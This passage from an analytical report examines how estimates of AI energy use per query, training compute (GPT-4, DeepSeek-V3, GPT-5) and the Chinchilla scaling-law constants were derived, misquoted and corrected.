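| Length of response | 500 tokens | Assumption, set above the average of about 260 in a large collection of chats | 500 tokens |
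| Arithmetic per token | 2 FLOP for each of 100 billion active parameters | Estimate, because OpenAI has not published the model's size | 10^14 FLOP |
| Chip speed | 989 trillion FLOP/s | Nvidia's specification for the H100 | 0.1 seconds on one chip |
| Utilisation | 10% of full speed | Rough assumption | 1 second on one chip |
| Power | 1,500 watts × 70% | Equipment ratings and tests of other models | 1,050 watt-seconds |

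An hour has 3,600 seconds, so 1,050 watt-seconds is about 0.29 Wh. The parameters are "active" because GPT-4o probably uses only part of its network for each token. Epoch's researchers thought the whole model had about 200 billion parameters, but used 400 billion, the top of their range, and assumed that a quarter were active. The 1,500 watts include each chip's share of the server and the data centre's overheads.

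The 10% utilisation matters most because the energy estimate is inversely proportional to it, so halving it to 5% would double the estimate. Epoch's researchers checked it against the prices that companies charge for running Llama 3.1 405B, a model of known size. Chips running at full speed would cost about 22 cents per million tokens, while customers paid $3.50 on average. If the companies make no profit, the chips run at about 6% of their top speed. That top speed is for lower-precision arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast, so the 6% corresponds to about 13% of the speed in the table. Any profit margin would make the true utilisation higher and the energy lower.

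Patel and Ahmad's server count implies 12.8 seconds of chip time per response, compared with one second in Epoch AI's estimate. Patel and Ahmad assume responses four times as long and a model with 1.75 times as many active parameters, which together account for a factor of seven. Most of the remaining difference arises because Epoch AI assumes newer chips. De Vries assumes less power per chip, about 800 watts compared with Epoch AI's 1,050, which reduces the overall energy gap to about a factor of ten.

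The two results therefore describe different responses, models and hardware. De Vries's 2.9 Wh could have been reasonable for long responses in early 2023, but nobody has published the data needed to check it. Epoch AI's 0.3 Wh is also an estimate, and other plausible assumptions give from 0.1 to 4 Wh for a similar query. Queries with long inputs use far more energy, because the model relates every token of the input to every other token. An input of 10,000 tokens, the length of a long magazine article, raises the estimate to about 2.5 Wh, and one of 100,000 tokens raises it to almost 40 Wh.

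In 2022, Luccioni and two colleagues measured a value close to the old figure, but on a different system. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, used 914 kWh over 230,768 requests, or about 4 Wh per request. It was running for research, received only 558 requests an hour and handled them one at a time. Commercial services process many requests together, which spreads the energy over more responses.

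### Averages, medians and what companies disclose

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in June 2025 that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh. Joshi, in *Big tech's selective disclosure masks AI's real climate impact*, notes that Altman didn't explain how he got the figure. Altman also didn't specify in that sentence which models the figure covers, or whether it includes energy for idle servers and cooling. The figure may be good, since OpenAI can measure this, but outsiders can check it only against Epoch's estimate, which is close.

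Two months later, Google published a figure and the method behind it. It found that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 Wh, including idle machines and data-centre overheads such as cooling. The median is the middle value when all prompts are ranked by energy use. Google explained that a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy, which pulls the mean away from typical use.

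Joshi objects that reporting the median hides heavy use. He is right if the goal is to estimate total energy, which is the number of prompts multiplied by the mean. Suppose that 99 prompts use 0.24 Wh each and one, with a very long document attached, uses 40 Wh. The median is still 0.24 Wh, but the mean is 0.64 Wh, and the long prompt accounts for more than 60% of the energy. Google's median does show how much energy an ordinary text prompt uses, but the company could easily have published the mean as well. The figure also leaves out images and video, which take more energy than text.

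*Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a more recent paper by Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues at Microsoft, covers both cases. They modelled large commercial services and got a median of 0.31 Wh per query, with half of their results between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. They conclude that well-known public figures overstate energy use by a factor of 4 to 20. They also estimate that total energy use could more than double if a tenth of queries involved long reasoning, which would require each long query to use over 11 times as much energy as an ordinary one (0.9 + 0.1 × 11 = 2). Microsoft sells AI services and has an interest in low figures, though it also knows unusually well how such services run.

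The comparison with search also needs a newer figure for the energy used per search. The Decoder's *A single ChatGPT query uses as much energy as a Google search* compares Altman's 0.34 Wh with Google's figure from 2009, as its full headline makes clear. Vanderbauwhede (2024), in *Estimating the Increase in Emissions caused by AI-augmented Search*, adjusted the 2009 figure for more efficient servers and data centres and got about 0.04 Wh per search. Altman's figure is about eight times that, so the "ten times" claim might be roughly right even if both of the original energy figures are now far too high. It might also be wrong, because many Google searches now produce an AI-generated summary.

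Most developers publish nothing that would settle such questions. Luccioni and colleagues report that in May 2025, 84% of the tokens on OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many companies' models, went through models with no environmental disclosure. Another 2% went through models whose developers had directly reported energy use or emissions.

### How much a forecast changes

Trindade Pereira passes on a simple forecast, in which 9 billion searches a day become AI queries and electricity demand rises by nearly 10 terawatt-hours (TWh, a trillion watt-hours) a year. The calculation is

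9 billion × 2.9 Wh × 365 ≈ 9.5 TWh

At 0.3 Wh per query, the total is about 1 TWh a year. The 9.5 TWh is "additional" only if people keep making the old searches. If AI queries replace them, the increase is 2.6 Wh per query, or 8.5 TWh a year.

The number of searches is also uncertain. Morgan Stanley's estimate of 3.3 trillion Google searches in 2022 comes to 9 billion a day. Patel and Ahmad, citing unnamed sources, wrote that Google handled about 320,000 a second, or nearly 28 billion a day. With the higher figure, the forecast is 29 TWh at 2.9 Wh per query and 3 TWh at 0.3 Wh. The IEA's more recent *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* finds that if simple AI text queries replaced all conventional searches, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of data centres' electricity use.

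A tenfold overestimate of the energy per query doesn't make forecasts of AI's total electricity demand ten times too high, because many of them never use a per-query figure. According to Scientific American's *The AI Boom Could Use a Shocking Amount of Electricity*, De Vries's own forecast, for example, starts from the expectation that Nvidia will ship 1.5 million AI servers a year by 2027, which would use at least 85.4 TWh annually at full capacity. That works out to 6.5 kilowatts per server, the same rating as in the ChatGPT calculation. If a response turns out to need a tenth of the energy, this forecast stays the same, and the servers can answer ten times as many questions. The forecast could still be wrong if Nvidia ships fewer servers or customers leave them idle.

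Queries also differ more than they used to. The IEA reports that energy per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but that video generation, reasoning and agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) can use hundreds or thousands of times as much as simple text. If 1% of requests used 1,000 times as much energy as the rest, the total would rise about elevenfold. The IEA's central projection for all data centres has stayed close to the one it made in 2025. It has consumption roughly doubling from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030. The difference between 1 and 9.5 TWh for search is small compared with either total.

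### Five cars

Another well-known figure lost its scope before ChatGPT existed. In 2019, Emma Strubell and colleagues estimated the emissions from training several language models. Their highest figure, 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide equivalent, was about the lifetime emissions of five cars, including fuel. It was for neural architecture search, which automatically tries many designs to find a good one. They estimated it from details in a Google paper, assuming typical hardware and average American electricity. The study's lowest figure was 26 pounds, about 24,000 times less.

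Luccioni and colleagues, who include Strubell, write that one of the 2019 study's authors posted a table with the five-cars estimate on Twitter, and that *MIT Technology Review* and *Forbes* reported it. By their account, readers came to treat the estimate as the footprint of training any AI model. Nine of the 100 news articles from 2025 still repeated the claim.

The estimate was also wrong for the search it described. In 2021, David Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, recalculated it using knowledge of how Google had run the search. They found that Strubell and colleagues had overestimated the energy by a factor of 18.7 even for an average organisation, because the search had tested designs on small stand-in models. With Google's own chips, data centres and electricity taken into account, the emissions were about 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower than the published estimate. Of that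 difference, the factor of 18.7 came from a misunderstanding of the search, while the remaining factor of nearly five arose because Strubell and colleagues had openly assumed average conditions rather than Google's.

Yet the five-car figure is too low for many of today's large models. Google reports about 1,248 tonnes for training its Gemma model family, more than four times the 2019 figure, and Meta reports 11,390 tonnes for Llama 3, about 40 times the 2019 figure. A reader who learned only that the number was 88 times too high might make another mistake about scope and dismiss emissions from training altogether.

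### New numbers without new measurements

Surfshark's *One ChatGPT query equals 7 sec of AC* (2026), an analysis by a company that sells privacy software, produces a new estimate by averaging old ones. It lists 0.3 Wh from Epoch AI, 3 Wh from de Vries, and 2.9 Wh from EPRI and the website BestBrokers, then rounds their mean of 2.07 Wh to 2. No study in the list found that a query uses 2 Wh. The 3 Wh and 2.9 Wh figures both go back to de Vries's commentary, so the average counts the 2023 estimate twice. The analysis also calls the EPRI and BestBrokers figures "measurements", although they come from that estimate.

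Surfshark then estimates that a query emits 4.32 grams of carbon dioxide, using a rate of 1.44 kg per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, 4.32 grams corresponds to 3 Wh, so the emissions figure still uses the old estimate that the average was supposed to replace.

Vanderbauwhede listed the five estimates he averaged for ChatGPT, which ranged from about 1 to 10 Wh, and noted that one was a collation of guesses from Reddit. Others came from blog posts, and the 2.9 Wh figure was again SemiAnalysis's. He concluded that a query most likely used 60 times as much energy as a conventional search. Readers can at least see what went into that result and decide how much to trust it.

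Others ask a chatbot, as the Global Footprint Network, an environmental research organisation, did to estimate the electricity behind its own AI-assisted studies. According to its *Digging Deeper*, published in August 2026, staff generated the estimates with several language models and then doubled them to account for training. A chatbot has no access to the power meters of the data centre it runs in. The response that the organisation printed summarises published figures, including Epoch's 0.3 Wh, Altman's 0.34 Wh and Google's 0.24 Wh. The doubling is an assumption for which the document gives no evidence.

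The organisation printed the questions and the response, and asked readers for better data. It also noted that de Vries's commentary implied about ten times as much electricity, and suggested that the chatbots' estimates might be biased low. De Vries had offered 2.9 Wh three years earlier as an upper limit for an early version of ChatGPT, but the organisation was using the figure to check estimates for much newer systems.

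## Estimates that stand in for undisclosed data: training compute and cost

AI companies know how much energy their queries use and how much compute they spend on training, but most publish neither. Training compute matters more for forecasts, because they use both its current level and its growth rate. Many forecasters take these values from Epoch AI's database. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, said in the AXRP podcast episode *37 - Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024) that "there's a lot of guesswork involved", because developers seldom report the numbers plainly.

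### Three ways to estimate training compute

The first method counts the arithmetic that the model needs:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2 FLOP. The training program then works backwards through the network to work out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or 4 FLOP. The formula multiplies the total of 6 FLOP by the number of parameters and the number of tokens. OpenAI published 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens for GPT-3, its large model of 2020, so the formula gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. In a "mixture of experts", only some parts of the network (the experts) handle each token, so the formula counts only the active parameters.

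The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieves. It is typically 30% to 50% for large runs, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods section of its database documentation. One worked example is ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI said took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. Epoch's researchers assumed 30% utilisation and 16-bit arithmetic, for which the V100's peak is 125 trillion FLOP/s, and so estimated 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. They prefer the first method when they have the data for it, because the second usually requires a guess about utilisation.

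When a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI's researchers infer a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. They use models with known compute to fit a curve for each benchmark that relates scores to compute, then read off the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score. Their estimate is the median across benchmarks. To test the method, they left out models with known compute and estimated that compute from the remaining models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. For example, DeepSeek-V2 used 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and the method gave 4.6 × 10^24.

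Anyone who then used these values to study how benchmark scores depend on compute would be reasoning circularly. The documentation warns against this, and the database has a field that records the method, so users can filter such values out unless they have copied only the column of numbers.

### GPT-4: two calculations from one leak

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without stating its size or training compute. That June, George Hotz, founder of the driving-software company Comma.ai, said the model consisted of eight experts with 220 billion parameters each. On 10 July, Patel and Wong (2023) gave SemiAnalysis's subscribers a much fuller account in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*. They said they had gathered the details "from many sources". Somebody soon posted these details on Twitter and Pastebin, and they spread through reposts such as *GPT-4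 Tokens* and press summaries such as The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023).

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | About 280 billion | The leak: two experts of 111 billion each, which leaves about 58 billion that every token uses |
| Tokens | 13 trillion | The leak, which counts repeated passes over the same text |
| Chips | 25,000 Nvidia A100s | The leak |
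| Time | 90 to 100 days | The leak |
| Utilisation | 32% to 36% | The leak |
| Peak speed per chip | 312 trillion FLOP/s | Nvidia's specification for 16-bit arithmetic |

The first method gives

6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

For the second, the middle of each range gives

25,000 × 312 trillion × 0.34 × 95 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI's database has 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, from the hardware method. The match is not independent confirmation, because although one calculation uses the model's design and the other uses the machines, the utilisation figure connects them. Utilisation is the arithmetic the model needed divided by the arithmetic the chips could have done at full speed. At full speed, 25,000 A100s would do 6.07 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days and 6.74 × 10^25 in 100 days. Dividing the first method's result by these two amounts gives 36% and 32%, the two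 ends of the leaked range.

So somebody very probably calculated the utilisation from the other leaked figures. If so, the two methods have to agree, whatever GPT-4's true compute was. If the leak had put the training data at 6.5 trillion tokens, they would have calculated a utilisation of 16% to 18%, and both methods would have given 1.1 × 10^25. Even if the utilisation came from OpenAI's own logs, every input except the chip's peak speed reached the public through one article with unnamed sources.

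Hotz's account doesn't help much either. The Decoder wrote that the SemiAnalysis report confirmed most of what he and others had shared. The totals do match, at 1.76 and about 1.8 trillion parameters, but Hotz described eight experts and SemiAnalysis described sixteen. If two of Hotz's larger experts handled each token, there would be at least 440 billion active parameters, and the compute estimate would rise to 3.4 × 10^25. Soumith Chintala, one of the creators of the programming tool PyTorch, responded that he might have heard the same thing and supposed that such information gets passed around, so Hotz and SemiAnalysis may have heard from the same people.

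The figures also changed as people reused them. Hotz's *A Really Big Computer* (geohot, 2023) gave the same 25,000 chips and about 90 days, but 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies a utilisation of about 50%. *GPT-4 "The Ultimate Revelation"* (Longport, 2023), an article on a Chinese investment site, gave 18 trillion parameters in its headline, but its text described GPT-4 as more than 10 times the size of GPT-3. A model with 18 trillion parameters would be about 100 times the size of GPT-3.

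One piece of evidence comes from another developer, Inflection, which reported that its Inflection-2.5 model used 40% of GPT-4's compute. It had earlier reported 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for the weaker Inflection-2. If the newer model used at least as much as the older one, GPT-4 used at least 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is close to the leaked value. But Inflection had no obvious access to OpenAI's records and may have taken its GPT-4 figure from the same leak. The estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP could well be right, but nobody outside OpenAI has been able to check it.

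### What the confidence labels mean, and where they disappear

Epoch AI gives each record in its database a confidence label. According to its *Changelog*, the labels have stood for 90% confidence intervals since June 2024. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. The documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative estimate, because that estimate relies on secondhand reports of the hardware and training duration.

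Taken literally, this means GPT-4's training compute was probably between 7 × 10^23 and 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The lower end is only about twice GPT-3's. That range may be too wide for compute, because each record has one label covering compute, parameters and dataset size, and the label reflects whichever is least certain. Epoch's separate list of models above 10^25 FLOP uses a different set of labels, so a reader who knows one scheme could easily misread the other. In that list, GPT-4 is "Low-precision", and "Speculative" mostly marks models for which Epoch gives no number.

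Epoch AI's own charts put a small question mark beside Speculative models, but other people's charts sometimes omit it. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* plots the largest estimate in the database to date, month by month, and replaces the individual labels with a general remark that estimates for recent and undisclosed models are uncertain. A running maximum also tends to pick out overestimates. If five models used about the same compute but their estimates vary, the line follows the highest estimate.

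Epoch's staff sometimes drop the qualifier too. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, uses GPT-4's training run as a unit of measurement. Lee writes that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do 23 such runs a month, or about 70 in "the 90 to 100 days it took to train the original GPT-4". Only the note on methods calls the duration an estimate. An error in the unit doesn't affect comparisons between data centres, because it cancels out, but it does change the number of runs. If GPT-4 used half as much compute as Lee assumes, the Atlanta site could do 46 runs a month.

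### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.576 million

Unlike GPT-4's developer, which disclosed nothing, the Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed a great deal about its V3 model in December 2024, but people still misquoted the cost. DeepSeek reported measuring 2.788 million hours of work by Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. It multiplied those hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million.

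Outsiders can partly check V3's reported chip-hours. The model has 37 billion active parameters, which anyone can confirm because DeepSeek released it, and DeepSeek says it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. From these figures, the first method gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a somewhat different formula and its own assumption about chip performance, and predicts about 2.5 million chip-hours, near the reported 2.8 million. This is a better test than the GPT-4 match because nobody derived the assumed chip performance from the reported hours, although the token count still comes from DeepSeek. The same calculation puts the cost at only $2.9 million because it assumes a much lower price per hour. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses $1.50 to $3 an hour for similar chips, and at those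 prices V3's reported hours would cost $4.2 million to $8.4 million.

DeepSeek's report states that the amount covers only the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and experiments. On release day, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that it was now possible to train a frontier-class model "for less than $6 million!" That is fair if "train" means the final run, by a team that already knows what works. In public discussion, people soon treated the amount as the whole cost of creating the model. Nathan Lambert objected in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, then added a note that his complaint was about the public reaction, since DeepSeek had been explicit about what the amount covered. heise online's *DeepSeek*, a German news report, also quoted the exclusion and called the rental cost hypothetical.

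Academic surveys nevertheless left it out:

- *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) gives the chip-hours and "approximately $5.5 million in cost".
- *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) attaches $5–6 million to V3's March 2025 update and compares it with about $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o.
- *LLMs4All* (2025) compares $5.6 million with $50–100 million for GPT-4.

These comparisons are fair only if both amounts cover the same things. The leaked cost of GPT-4's training was $63 million, or slightly more than $1 per chip-hour for the final run. On that basis, V3 cost about one-eleventh as much, mostly because it used less than a sixth of the compute. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o took 1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. At 30% utilisation and $2 per H100-hour, that would cost $19 million to $94 million, so the survey's $100 million is slightly above the range.

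Leaving out the exclusion matters most to someone who plans to build a model. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments choosing between those options, lists $5.576M for V3 in a column headed "Cost (USD)". The same table notes that another model's $0.53M is the cost of one training stage, so it could have included a similar note on V3.

The cost of the whole effort is harder to estimate. Lambert, an informed outsider, guessed that experiments before the final run probably used two to four times as much compute as the run itself, and that operating DeepSeek for a year might cost close to $500 million. Denain and Wu had better data for two other Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending on research compute when they went public in January 2026. Final training runs accounted for an estimated 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. At OpenAI,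 the share was 9.6% in 2024. If DeepSeek's share was between 9.6% and 22.6%, V3's $5.576 million would correspond to $25 million to $58 million of research compute, excluding salaries. DeepSeek's actual share is unknown, and three companies are a small sample.

Automated fact-checks can also misstate where a number came from. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a method for testing AI research assistants, includes an example in which a model checked the statement that V3 took "2,788M" chip-hours and cost about $5.6 million. The model correctly identified the hours as a thousand times too high. But it also called the $5.6 million a "community-derived estimate" that was not in DeepSeek's paper, although the paper reports it. One of the two sources it cited was a Medium blog post. A human annotator had accepted the original statement. The final review sided with the model because of the thousandfold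 error and did not mention the false claim about the source.

### From estimates to trend lines and legal thresholds

Estimates like those for GPT-4 are used as data points in trend lines. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a range of 4x to 6x. It also found that training costs grew 2.4x a year across 45 models, including GPT-4. The hardware data for those models came from developers' disclosures or credible third-party reports.

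When a growth rate is calculated from only two models, one uncertain value can change it substantially. GPT-3 appeared in mid-2020 and GPT-4 about 2.8 years later. If GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, compute grew 67-fold, or 4.5x a year. If it used a third as much, the growth was 3.0x a year, and if it used three times as much, 6.6x. A further thousandfold increase would take 4.6 years at 4.5x a year, 6.2 years at 3.0x and 3.7 years at 6.6x. A line fitted to dozens of models is much less sensitive to any single one, provided that the errors are unrelated. A shared mistake about utilisation that grew over time would change the slope of the whole line.

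Laws also use training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required reports on models above 10^26 FLOP until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same threshold.

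A bad outside estimate can make it harder for others to tell which models the law covers, though it doesn't change what the law requires of developers, who know their own compute. Epoch AI lists 33 models that it believes exceed 10^25 FLOP. Only Inflection-2's entry describes the value as directly reported by the developer, and eight models have no numerical estimate. Twelve of the other 25 have values at or below 2.2 × 10^25, so an average-sized error for the benchmark method could put them below the threshold. One of the twelve is Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, estimated at 1.6 × 10^25 from benchmark scores. Epoch AI names another 22 models that it thinks are below the threshold but can't rule out.

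Policymakers also want to know how many models a threshold will cover in future. Epoch AI projects that tens to hundreds of models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030. If Denain and Wu's shares are typical, a law that also counted all the experiments behind a model would cover far more models than one that counted only the final run.

### GPT-5 and the habit of extrapolating

Until 2025, OpenAI had increased training compute by roughly 100x with each whole-numbered GPT. According to the Transformer newsletter article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, continuing that pattern implied about 10^27 FLOP for GPT-5. A participant in the prediction market *How much compute will be used to train GPT-5?* reached the same value from a different trend. Epoch AI had estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok-3, and compute at the frontier was doubling about every five months, so a model released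 four to seven months later should use around 10^27. Under the market's rules, a database of estimates would decide the winner if OpenAI published no figure, in which case people were betting on what an estimate would be.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The next month, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argued that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released in February. Developers had found that spending more on teaching models to reason during post-training, the stage after a model learns from its main body of text, gave unusually large gains. By Epoch's rough calculation, this could cut the pre-training needed for a given performance about tenfold. A model that would have needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could now perform as well with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training.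 OpenAI, under pressure from competitors, lacked time for the experiments and data needed to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5.

That is an inference, because OpenAI disclosed neither model's compute. Estimates for GPT-4.5 alone differ widely. Epoch AI's list gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, estimated from benchmark scores, which is three times GPT-4's value. tmychow writes in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* that "we know" GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute. In its study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days. The midpoints of those ranges, with the chips running at a third of peak speed, give 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about four times the benchmark estimate and about twelve times GPT-4's value, close to tmychow's factor of ten. If these higher estimates are right, it is easier to believe that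 GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5.

If Epoch AI is right about GPT-5, the forecasters' mistake was to assume that OpenAI's next flagship would come from one of the industry's largest training runs. The 5x-a-year trend describes those runs, and it continued with Grok-3 and Grok 4. Epoch estimates that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, while growth of 5x a year would have meant 56 times. Another weakness of the 100x pattern is that it depends on the names OpenAI chooses. Epoch's researchers think GPT-4.5 probably began as an attempt at GPT-5. If OpenAI had called it GPT-5, the same training run would have counted as a smaller-than-expected step up.

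Epoch's conclusion also covers only the final training run. Its researchers thought OpenAI probably used more total compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because projected spending on research compute had risen from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A headline saying GPT-5 took less compute can therefore mislead in the same way as DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure.

### Estimates for the models of 2026

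The same article predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but checking the prediction requires the training compute of both models, which outsiders can only estimate. Developers also haven't disclosed training compute for any of the closed 2026 releases in Costa's audit. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP includes no models from after 2025.

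Outsiders can learn more about the companies than about their individual models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers use for research, training and running their models. Estimating the training compute of a single model from these figures means guessing what share of the chips was used to train it and for how long. If a developer used 200,000 H100s for three months at 40% of their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, the total would be about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. With half the chips and half the utilisation, it would be 3 × 10^26, which is below Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Developers publish nothing that would show which figure was closer.

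## Fitted values treated as constants: scaling laws

Developers can use the same amount of compute to train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. They choose with a *scaling law*, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its training data and its compute. The best known came from DeepMind in 2022. Its constants are estimates from a few hundred fairly small training runs, yet researchers used them in forecasts for two years before a replication found that they didn't fit the data.

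### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. They summarised the results in one formula:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 1.9 corresponds to a typical probability of about 15%. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The rest are constants that somebody has to estimate:

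- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited training text, because nobody can predict every word.
- A / N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters. A sets its size, and α sets how quickly it shrinks as the model grows.
- B / D^β is the extra loss from limited training data, with B and β playing the same roles.

The printed values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

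To find the best model size for a compute budget C, use the approximation C = 6ND and replace D with C / (6N). The loss then depends only on N:

L = E + A × N^(−α) + B × (6N / C)^β

As N grows, the second term falls and the third rises, because a larger model leaves less compute for data. The loss is lowest where its derivative is zero, which gives

αA × N^(−α) = βB × (6N / C)^β

At that point, making the model 1% larger reduces the loss by as much as the corresponding cut in training data increases it. Solving for N gives

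N = G × (C / 6)^a, where a = β / (α + β) and G = (αA / βB)^(1 / (α + β))

The exponent a determines how developers should divide extra compute between parameters and tokens. If a is 0.5, developers with a hundred times more compute should use ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens.

### Three methods and an interval that was too narrow

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a in three ways. First, they trained each size of model for four different lengths of time, found the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute, and measured how the size of the best model grew with compute. Second, they trained models of various sizes at each of nine compute budgets, then fitted a parabola to loss against model size for each budget to find the size with the lowest loss. Third, they fitted all five constants of the formula to the final losses at once.

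| Method | Exponent a | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Best run at each level of compute | 0.50 | 0.488 to 0.502 |
| 2. Parabolas at nine budgets | 0.49 | 0.462 to 0.534 |
| 3. Full formula | 0.46 | 0.454 to 0.455 |

The third interval is about 70 times narrower than the second, and it doesn't contain the method's estimate of 0.46. The printed exponents give 0.28 / 0.62, or 0.452, which is also outside the interval. A reader could have noticed both problems in 2022 with simple arithmetic.

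Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their main conclusion by training a large model. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The three methods put the best size for Gopher's compute budget between 40 and 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues chose 70 billion, trained the model on 1.4 trillion tokens and called it Chinchilla. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

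That result is good evidence for training smaller models on more data. It can't show whether 70 billion parameters was a better choice than 40 billion, because it comes from only one large model of the new kind. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. The rule fits the first two methods and does not depend on the constants that forecasters borrowed, which came from the third.

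### Data recovered from a figure

Besiroglu, Erdil and two colleagues at Epoch AI refitted the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They did not have the original losses, so they reconstructed them from a figure that plots each training run as a dot. The dot's position gives the run's compute and model size, and its colour gives the loss. The colour scale has only 256 shades, which limits the precision of each loss to about 0.01. The researchers recovered 245 runs and excluded five with very little training data and unusually high losses. Including those five in the fit led to the same conclusions.

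Their refitted formula is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

It gives a = 0.51, in line with the first two methods. In 90% of the runs, it also predicts the loss better than the printed constants do.

Besiroglu and colleagues found two causes for the difference, one of which was rounding. Comments in the source files of Hoffmann and colleagues' paper give β as 0.2849, but the paper prints 0.28. Because β is an exponent, this rounding inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

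The other cause was that the optimiser, the program that searches for the best-fitting constants, stopped too early. It adjusts the constants repeatedly until the improvement seems too small to continue. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller. Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author, confirmed the mistake after the first version of the replication appeared.

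The early stop also explains the narrow interval. Hoffmann and colleagues repeatedly refitted the formula to random subsets of their runs to see how much the constants varied. Because the optimiser stopped almost immediately each time, the constants barely changed.

Besiroglu and colleagues calculated how many runs would justify an interval that narrow. Their own 80% interval for a was about 0.05 wide, or 50 times wider. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so they would need 50^2, or 2,500, times their 240 runs, for a total of 600,000. The replication prints this calculation as 240 × 2116 = 600,000, although the product is about 508,000. The 2,116 is the square of 46, the ratio before it was rounded to 50. Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500 runs, far below either total.

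The refitted constants are also estimates. B is reported as 2085.43 with a standard error of 1,293, more than half its value, so six digits are far more than the data justify. A larger B with a larger β can fit the same runs almost equally well.

Shape of Code's *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a blog post, soon checked the replication by extracting the plotted points directly from the original PDF. The compute values matched Epoch's to five decimal places, but the model sizes differed by about 10%. The model-size axis has no tick marks, so Epoch's researchers had estimated the positions of some of its values from the height of the printed labels. The blogger reported this as an error.

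Besiroglu replied that the blogger's reference line, which appeared to mark 40 billion parameters, was probably at 39.5 or 39.6 billion. In another panel of the figure, it was at 39.554 billion. According to an update to the post, that small difference is enough to explain the 10% gap on a logarithmic axis, so the supposed error may have come from the blogger's reference point. Using the blogger's model sizes has little effect on the fit anyway, since α changes from 0.35 to 0.33, about one standard error, and β remains at 0.37.

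### The difference at Chinchilla's budget

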